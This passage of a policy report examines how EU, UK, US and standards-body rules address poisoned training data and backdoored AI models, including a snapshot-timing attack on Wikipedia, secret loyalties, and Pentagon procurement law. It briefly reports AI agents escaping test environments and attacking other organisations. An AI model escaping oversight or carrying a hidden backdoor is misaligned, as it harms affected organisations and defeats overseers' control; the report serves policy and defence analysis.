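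Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make malicious edits just before a copy is made and have them included before editors notice. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. Checking a hash wouldn't catch the edits, because they would already be in the published copy. The agencies instead suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

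Web-crawled data is even harder to verify, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest relying on information that appears on many independent sites. They recommend that organisations unable to vet the data properly avoid web-crawled datasets until there are better ways to establish trust. Few developers of general-purpose language models could follow that advice without giving up a major source of training text.

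The main recommendation for an organisation that uses someone else's model is to ask for a formal certification that the training data contained no *known* compromised material. A developer could honestly sign this even if its data contained poisoned material it had not found. The agencies acknowledge that filtering malicious data is "a best-effort endeavor" and say that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods. They would like developers to provide test results showing how well their filters work, which would give buyers more evidence than the certification alone.

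The guidance suggests that when there are only a few poisoned examples, developers can add clean data to "outnumber" them. Experiments published five months later by Souly and colleagues undermine this advice, at least against simple backdoors.

The guidance also offers a rule of thumb for models already in use: gradual changes in performance probably result from changing input data, while sudden changes are more likely to indicate an attack. A backdoor would cause neither kind of change until someone triggered it.

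### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, names data poisoning as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The government intended the code from the start as the basis for an international standard.

In April 2025, ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, and in December it adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the UK would soon update its code to match.

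ETSI's standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) divides responsibility among developers, the "system operators" who deploy AI, and those who control the data. The local firm would count as both a developer and a system operator because it adapts the model and deploys it for the council. The standard doesn't apply to academics who build systems purely for research.

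The word "backdoor" appears nowhere in the standard, but several provisions bear on poisoned models. In ETSI's drafting, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone claiming to meet the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation:

- Developers **shall** publish hashes of the model components they release.
- Developers who train on public data **shall** document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it.
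- That record **should** include the web address of each source and the date and time of collection.
- Operators that choose a poorly documented model **shall** justify the choice in writing, assess the risks, add safeguards and share the documentation with users.
- Developers and operators **shall** re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", and wants them to be able to check whether a reported attack affected their datasets. They need the data's web address and collection date to do that, but the standard only recommends recording them. A developer could meet the standard with a general description of its web data and still be unable to tell whether it had collected a particular poisoned page.

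The rule on poorly documented models could have more effect. The local firm would have to explain to the council why it chose a model with undisclosed training data. But a reason such as having no other supplier would satisfy the standard, so the rule wouldn't necessarily stop the purchase. Re-running evaluations could reveal that someone had swapped or damaged a model, but would probably miss a dormant backdoor.

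### NIST's taxonomy and unfinished profile

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives security teams a common vocabulary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre uses the taxonomy's codes throughout the supply-chain guidance, linking data poisoning to five types of attack and model poisoning to three. Poor-quality or biased data has no code because the taxonomy classifies deliberate attacks, so someone who uses it as a complete checklist could overlook accidental vulnerabilities.

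NIST is also adapting its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), with comments due by 30 January 2026. The profile is meant for any organisation that uses AI, and covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

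NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026, according to *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025). It held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, however, the project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft. The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, following an executive order that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents.

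NIST has finished one shorter document that mentions backdoors. In October 2026 it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Actions caused by a planted backdoor count as instructed by the attacker, so they don't by themselves make an event a control incident.

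The distinction makes sense in theory, since a backdoored agent is carrying out someone's wishes. But an organisation whose agent has just copied files without permission won't know whether the cause is a backdoor or an accidental flaw, so it would have to contain the agent before classifying the incident.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response publication and cover incidents involving training data, models and the AI supply chain.

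### How voluntary advice can become binding

A standard can become compulsory if a law refers to it, but this doesn't appear to have happened with EN 304 223. The listing from EVS, the Estonian standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), shows "None" under related directives or regulations. This makes it different from the harmonised standards that companies can use to show compliance with EU law.

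Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that federal procurement rules already require contractors to implement some NIST security publications. The rules could also require the Cyber AI Profile once NIST finishes it. Courts might use the profile even without a formal change in the law. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could treat it as a benchmark for reasonable security, although that is a prediction about a preliminary draft.

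A buyer can also make the advice legally binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. The council could require the local firm to supply signed files, an AI bill of materials and the records described in EN 304 223. But the firm couldn't hand over training records that the base model's developer had never published, so the council would have to accept the gaps or insist on a different model.

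## What does European Union law require?

European Union law requires some developers to protect their AI against poisoning, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no backdoor. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has rules for high-risk AI systems that name data poisoning and model poisoning, but they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, its class for the most capable models, already apply. These rules don't mention poisoning, but a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with them does.

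| Instrument | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing | Adopted, applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Adopted, applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary |
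| prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems | Draft |

### Article 15 and the words "where appropriate"

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The council's assistant probably wouldn't qualify if it only drafted letters, but it could if it helped decide who receives welfare benefits.

Article 15(5), quoted in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how it behaves. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must take measures "where appropriate" against specific kinds of attack, including those on the training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The base model in the council's assistant is a pre-trained component, so the local firm is also responsible for guarding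 against a backdoor in it.

The phrase "where appropriate" lets the firm make the initial judgment about whether it needs such measures and how extensive they should be. The Act requires only that protections suit the circumstances and the risks, and appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define terms such as "robustness" and "cybersecurity". One firm might run a backdoor scanner on the base model and check every fine-tuning example. Another might check only the examples and argue that scanners are too unreliable. Both could claim to comply, because Article 15 doesn't set a detection rate or name kinds of trigger. It also doesn't say whether a firm may build on a model with undisclosed training data.

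Flexible wording makes sense because companies could not meet an unqualified duty to detect backdoors with current methods, and a fixed test could quickly go out of date. The wording lets regulators expect more as detection improves, but companies will need to know what regulators expect at any given time.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15 fits an outsider who plants poisoned web pages much better than an executive who gives the company's own model a secret loyalty, because the executive isn't a third party and may have had authority to change the model. The list of attacks in the same paragraph doesn't specify who the attacker must be, and it also covers "model flaws". A regulator could therefore argue that Article 15 covers insiders, but the text doesn't settle the question.

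### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a technical standard, *prEN 18282* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), that is supposed to make Article 15 more precise. If they adopt it and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, it will become a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

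Public comment on the draft ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the project listing for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). CEN does not appear to have published a final version by 4 December. The description in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* repeats the Act's list of attacks and the words "where appropriate", but it also states that the standard will include objective criteria for deciding on technical solutions. Those criteria will determine whether the standard adds much to the law.

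To finish AI standards faster, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage could skip its final vote. Comments from that stage would then wait for the next version. Even if a researcher had pointed out in June that prEN 18282 overlooked triggers based on meaning, the first edition could appear without a correction. The listing for prEN 18282 still shows a final vote as a later step, so it isn't clear whether this draft will skip it.

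### Why the high-risk rules start late

The AI Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the delay is 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for regulated products.

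Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) cites two reasons for the delay from the law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. Harmonised standards were late, and member states were late in setting up their national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet Article 15 with no agreed way to show compliance, and some countries might have had no authority to check it.

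The reasons for the delay are stronger for some duties than for others. A company can't follow a detection standard that doesn't exist, but it can already record where its fine-tuning data came from, check the hash of a base model and choose a supplier that documents its training. The delay also postpones the legal pressure to take these simple steps. And because the new dates are fixed, companies will be in the same position in December 2027 if the standard is late again.

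A stronger objection concerns existing systems. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment system sold in November 2027 with a poisoned base model could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply eventually, but the Act's original text gave them until August 2030, so a city council could still be using a system with no Article 15 duties after the new date.

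### What Article 55 requires of the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also put a less compute-intensive model in this class. Article 55 then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
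- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The developer must also report serious incidents, a duty that exists alongside separate reporting rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

A widely used model can fall below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3, the base model for R1, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold. Unless the Commission designated such a model, its developer would have no duties under Article 55.

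Adversarial testing could expose a backdoor if the testers happened to use the trigger, but Article 55 doesn't require them to look for backdoors. It requires testing to find systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market. A backdoor that inserted security holes into the software of thousands of companies would have a large enough effect, but a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because much smaller models can also carry backdoors. A sophisticated secret loyalty fits the definition better, since a model would need considerable skill to advance someone's interests on its own initiative.

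### What the Code of Practice says about tampering

In July 2025, the Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help developers meet these duties. Georgetown University's CSET calls the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

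The chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Backdoors and secret loyalties aren't on the list. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and concentration of power is one of the examples they must consider. Someone who gave a model a secret loyalty might well be trying to gain power, so a careful developer would have reason to examine that possibility.

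Tampering with training data comes up in two places. The part on risk analysis lists a review of the data for signs of poisoning as one of eight suggested ways to gather information, so a signatory could skip it and use some of the others, such as literature reviews and expert interviews. The part on security requires signatories to reduce the risk of sabotage by checking training data for signs of tampering or taking another measure that achieves the same result.

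The Code doesn't specify how thorough the check must be. A developer could search for known malicious documents, compare stored data with earlier hashes or test a sample by hand. Any of these could miss a few hundred poisoned documents in a very large web crawl.

Samwald and colleagues include senior managers, researchers, infiltrators and AI models themselves among insider threats. The inclusion of senior managers matches Banerjee and Aarne's warning about executives. Signatories to the Code must run background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, train employees to recognise insider threats and periodically test the integrity of personnel. These measures are more likely to stop a new recruit with a false identity than a chief executive who can overrule the security team. The Code also includes independent oversight and protection for whistleblowers,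 which may help more with executives.

The Code requires signatories to set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state attackers. It describes the non-state attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. It adds "other expected threat actors" but does not name governments. The explicit minimum therefore leaves out nation-states, which Banerjee and Aarne rate as the most likely attackers.

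The rules on weights are the most detailed. Signatories must keep a register of every stored copy, encrypt the copies, restrict access to data centres, require multi-factor authentication and review access rights at least every six months. They must also receive an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. These rules mainly protect against theft. Access controls would also make it harder to replace the weights with a poisoned set, but the chapter, unlike ETSI's standard, doesn't require hashes that would reveal the replacement.

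The concern with theft also explains why the chapter exempts a model from all the security measures if at least one open-weight model is more capable. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than one available for free. But the exemption doesn't make sense for sabotage, because a government department may use the weaker model anyway, and a backdoor in it would do just as much damage. The exemption removes the duty to check training data for tampering and leaves only the optional review.

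The security measures also end when a developer publishes the weights. That is reasonable for encryption and access controls, because published weights no longer need protection from theft. The developer should already have checked the data by then, but the security commitment does not require another check if someone later reports a poisoned website.

### Who signed, and what others must show

The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the Arabic-language news site Arab48. In July 2025, Meta announced that it wouldn't sign, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

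Signing the Code brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties. It can use other appropriate methods to show that it meets them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's guidelines suggest that the developer compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences.

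A non-signatory could, for example, omit the Code's check for tampered data and argue that its other security measures are adequate. The Commission would have to decide whether that was enough for Article 55, which doesn't mention tampering. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, thinks the Commission will use the Code as a benchmark anyway. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission expects companies to sign or to comply with the three chapters in another way.

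### What the Commission has asked developers

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine for a developer is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This grace period covers DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025.

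The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The other set, on safety and security, went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients of requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

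The certification company Nemko Digital reports that the security questions covered protection against theft by people or other AI systems, outside testers' access to models, the response to those testers' recommendations, and monitoring after release. None of these topics is specifically about poisoned data or backdoors. The questions emphasize theft, as the Code does, although a developer's answers about access controls could reveal how easily an insider might alter a model.

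In the autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

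Those proceedings could clarify how far the Act applies before a model is released, which matters for backdoors planted during training. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether it covers the test incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The developer has to meet the Act's duties by the time it markets the model, but it is less clear how far the Commission can intervene during training.

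The AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Three civil society groups argue in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify them. Verification is particularly hard for data tampering, because the Commission would need access to the data or the model to check a developer's report that it had found no tampering.

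### Who answers for a poisoned base model?

Suppose the council's assistant contains a backdoor that came from the base model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the local firm that fine-tuned this model normally becomes responsible for it only if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A firm that can't find out the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

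Few fine-tuning projects come close to the lower limit. If the firm trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of council documents, it would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost 800 times less than that, so the original developer would remain the provider of the model.

Computing power is a convenient measure, but it has little to do with poisoning, which can take very few documents. A contractor could add a backdoor during fine-tuning with so little computing power that the firm wouldn't become the provider of a general-purpose model. The original developer wouldn't be responsible in any practical sense either, since its own model was clean.

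The firm has separate duties as the provider of the finished assistant. If the assistant is high-risk, Article 15 will eventually apply to the whole system, including any backdoor the firm inherited. The Act requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. This helps a firm that buys a model under a negotiated contract, but a small firm that downloads one from a hosting site is much less likely to get the developer to negotiate.

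If the original developer has broken its own duties, the local firm can complain to the AI Office. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint could lead to a request for information, although it wouldn't establish liability. The firm would need evidence that the developer failed to secure or document the model. A backdoor alone wouldn't be enough, because a developer can take adequate precautions and still miss one.

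Fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. It covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property and lost data, so the council would have to rely on its contract for its own losses. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. The defence could be strong for a backdoor that current methods can't find.

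### The exemptions for open-source models and military use

The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation requirements. To qualify, they must publish the weights and allow anyone to use, modify and share the model, so an open-weight model with a restrictive licence may not count. Arab48 notes that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and that every developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

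This exemption affects the council. The developer of a closed model has to tell firms that build on it about the type and origin of its training data, where applicable. The developer of an exempt open-source model doesn't have to, so the local firm may have only the public summary. The Commission's template for that summary asks for the top 10 per cent of scraped web domains by amount of content taken. A small site that an attacker had set up to poison the model would probably not appear.

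The exemption applies to the model's developer, not to a high-risk system built with the model. The local firm must therefore comply with Article 15 even if it builds on an open-source model, which may leave it with less information.

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. Banerjee and Aarne's backdoored military drone would therefore be exempt. If an army used a commercial general-purpose model, the developer would still have its ordinary duties for the version on the EU market. But the Act wouldn't require the army or its contractor to check the military version for a backdoor, so any such duty would have to come from national law or the contract.

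## What does the US government require of the models it buys?

The most specific US rules on tampered models apply to the military, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. Congress has told the Pentagon to protect the AI it buys against data poisoning and to write those protections into its contracts. Separate laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage a product or add a harmful function to it. None of these laws requires anyone to show that a model has no backdoor.

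Procurement law comes closest to mentioning hidden vulnerabilities explicitly, partly because Congress has passed little else on AI. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. A buyer also has more freedom than a regulator, because it can turn down a model without proving that the supplier broke a law. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *CMMC For AI?* (2026) that the Pentagon's terms may become standard outside defence because it buys so much.

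### What the defence act requires, and by when

The NDAA for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Seven of its sections relate to hidden vulnerabilities, although none of them uses the word "backdoor".

| Section | What it requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for all AI the Pentagon uses | 16 June 2026, with a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework for AI contractors | None for the framework, but a progress update by 16 June 2026 |
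| 1533 | A team to set up model assessments | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| 6601 | National Security Agency guidance on theft and sabotage | None |
| 6603 | Testing standards for intelligence agencies | None |
| 1532 | Removal of DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems | 17 January 2026 |
| 6604 | Rules for removing DeepSeek's application from intelligence systems | 16 February 2026 |

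The security policy, the progress update and the assessment team were all due in June 2026. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced the policy or the team. This is only weak evidence that it missed the deadlines, because the act requires it to report to congressional committees but doesn't require it to publish anything. Contractors and the public therefore can't easily find out whether the Pentagon has complied.

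### Data poisoning in Pentagon contracts

Section 1513 is the one that mentions data poisoning. The framework must cover supply chain risks "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as tampering, theft and insider threats, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. The Pentagon must then amend its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. Until it does, section 1513 places no duties on contractors.

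The framework will cover more than the finished model, because the act defines the technology to include the weights, the data and methods used in development, and the software used for evaluation. But the duties will apply only to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI.

If a contractor fine-tuned an open-weight model to summarise intelligence reports, the contractor would have to follow the framework, but the original developer wouldn't if it had no agreement with the Pentagon. Like the city council's software firm, the contractor couldn't hand over training records it never received. The framework could bar models with undocumented training data, but the act leaves that decision to the Pentagon.

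The act prioritizes the most capable systems, and its strictest level of protection should resemble that of national security systems. This priority, like the exemption in the EU's Code of Practice, makes more sense for theft than for sabotage, since a saboteur's best target could be a fairly simple image classifier in a drone. The act partly allows for this by also tying the level of security to the harm that tampering would cause. However, the Pentagon must weigh any benefit against the resulting slowdown in AI development, so it could justify quite light rules.

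Congress wants the framework to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. CMMC took years to come into effect. The framework must also cover incident reporting. More detailed reporting duties have only been proposed, in Senate bill S. 4656 and a House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal 2027.

Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* both report that the policy it requires must address data poisoning. The enacted text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) doesn't mention data poisoning, but its list of threats includes model tampering, malicious code in model files and "supply chain attacks". A policy could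 reasonably treat poisoned data as a supply chain attack.

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". That phrase describes a planted backdoor quite well but, like the AI Act's "unauthorised third parties", it may not cover one planted by an executive who had the authority to change the model.

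### A rule for code written by AI

A narrower Pentagon rule, an instruction on software development, took effect on 8 September 2026 and treats code written by AI as unverified. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the code must go through the same or similar security testing as code written by people, and a person must approve any change to a security-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

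Reviewing code, whichever model wrote it, could help against a coding assistant that leaves security holes only in software for a defence ministry, because nobody has to find the model's backdoor first. Reviewers may still miss a subtle hole. The method also works only where a model's output can wait for review, so a drone operator can't check every decision this way.

### Who will assess the Pentagon's models?

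*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (ETO AGORA, 2025) creates a team, led by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to design a common framework for assessing models. The framework must include testing procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model. The section doesn't say that the tests must look for hidden behaviour.

The Pentagon then has to assess its "major" AI systems, a term with three conditions:

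- The system affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations or other functions of the department, such as planning or personnel management.

A translation tool for an entire command would probably qualify as a major system, but a targeting system with 200 trained operators wouldn't, even though a backdoor in it could kill people. The Pentagon may also assess smaller systems, and the team must write guidelines for all future models, but the requirement to complete an assessment by 2028 covers only major systems.

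The office that leads this work is short of staff in a related area. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of the 10 posts for overseeing responsible use of AI by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The shortage suggests that the office had little spare capacity when the assessment work was due to begin. It doesn't show that the assessment team lacks people, because the team is a separate body with members from across the department.

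The Pentagon's priorities may affect the assessments as much as staffing does. Kraus notes that its January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board". He thinks the assessments may therefore emphasize safety less than the act suggests. He is more hopeful about cybersecurity, where he thinks the Pentagon and Congress broadly agree.

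### Guidance and testing for intelligence agencies

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (ETO AGORA, 2025) requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign governments. The sentence that creates this duty mentions only theft, but the list of required contents adds sabotage. The agency must identify points in the supply chain where access would let an adversary compromise an AI system's integrity, which is close to listing the places where someone could plant a backdoor.

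The guidance will be advisory, and the agency may classify it. A classified version could describe real attacks more frankly, but the developers who most need it might not have clearance to read it. The guidance also focuses on nation-states, so it may be less useful against insiders working for themselves.

Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to have standards for testing models in proportion to risk. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* lists the qualities to measure, including performance, safety and trustworthiness, across common tasks such as translation and recognising objects. The list doesn't include security or tampering, and a model with a dormant backdoor could do well on every item.

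The section's other requirement may be more useful for finding backdoors. It calls for standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before buying them. If an agency has a model's weights in such an environment, it can send the model prompts and also run a scanner such as Microsoft's. The act doesn't require agencies to run scanners, though, and the supplier of a closed model might refuse to hand over the weights.

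### What does banning DeepSeek achieve?

Two sections of the act exclude AI because of where it comes from. Section 1532, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, requires the Pentagon to remove all AI developed by DeepSeek, by its parent High Flyer, or by companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. The requirement also covers AI from any company in which High Flyer has at least a 20 per cent stake. Contractors may not use this AI to perform a Pentagon contract, though they may use it for other work. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism.

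For other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the Secretary only has to *consider* issuing guidance that excludes their AI. The Congressional Research Service and WilmerHale both describe the section as a ban on AI from all four countries, which goes further than the enacted text. A model from Alibaba, for example, isn't banned unless the Secretary decides that it poses a risk to national security and issues the guidance.

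The rule for intelligence agencies, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604*, is narrower still. It covers the "DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service. That clearly includes the company's chatbot, but it is less clear whether it includes DeepSeek's published weights when an agency runs them on its own computers with its own software.

A ban has an advantage over testing because nobody has to find a flaw first. Neither section depends on a test result, although the government has also evaluated DeepSeek's models. The Pentagon can block the application, which stops staff from sending sensitive information to the company's servers. It can also delete the official model files, along with any backdoor they might contain.

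Freshfields, another law firm, compares the ban to the 2019 law that excluded telecommunications equipment associated with the Chinese company Huawei. The legal method is similar, but AI models are harder to trace than network routers, which a buyer can usually trace to a factory. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model, fine-tune it and publish the result under another name.

The act doesn't specify whether the new model would still be AI "developed by" DeepSeek if an American company did this. "Successor" most naturally means a later model from DeepSeek. A contractor could argue that the American company had developed the new model, while the Pentagon could reply that DeepSeek had done nearly all the work. On the contractor's reading, a model with almost the same weights as a banned one could be legal. A backdoor in the banned model might well carry over, since Hu and colleagues found that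 some backdoors survive clean post-training.

The law would be hard to enforce even if it clearly covered models derived from DeepSeek's, because a fine-tuned copy no longer matches DeepSeek's files and its AI bill of materials may leave out the base model. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by requiring contractors to declare every base model in a product and by rejecting products with an incomplete development history.

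The ban also does nothing about tampering that doesn't depend on the developer's nationality. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages can get them into an American developer's training data as well as a Chinese developer's, and a disloyal employee can tamper with a model at an American company too.

### The power to exclude a "supply chain risk"

Other laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of what the supplier, or someone else, might do to a product. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) calls this a "supply chain risk". Its definition covers anyone who might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. A backdoor is a maliciously introduced function, so this definition is probably the closest federal law comes to describing one.

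An older power, section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces, uses a narrower definition that covers only the risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Both definitions concern risk, so the Pentagon can act without first finding a flaw in a product.

Until 2026 lawyers associated FASCSA mainly with hostile or compromised suppliers. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, then used both powers against Anthropic. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier model developer to deploy its models on classified government networks. It did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it kept both limits when the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use".

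On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth signed the FASCSA determination on 3 March. He found that Claude presented a significant risk, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was urgent. The Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

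### The two court rulings

The government argued that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing things the Pentagon considered necessary and believed its contract allowed. It pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that the model had refused some of the government's requests. Anthropic replied that it had been open about its limits and was enforcing them in good faith. It also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety and had skipped the notice the law requires.

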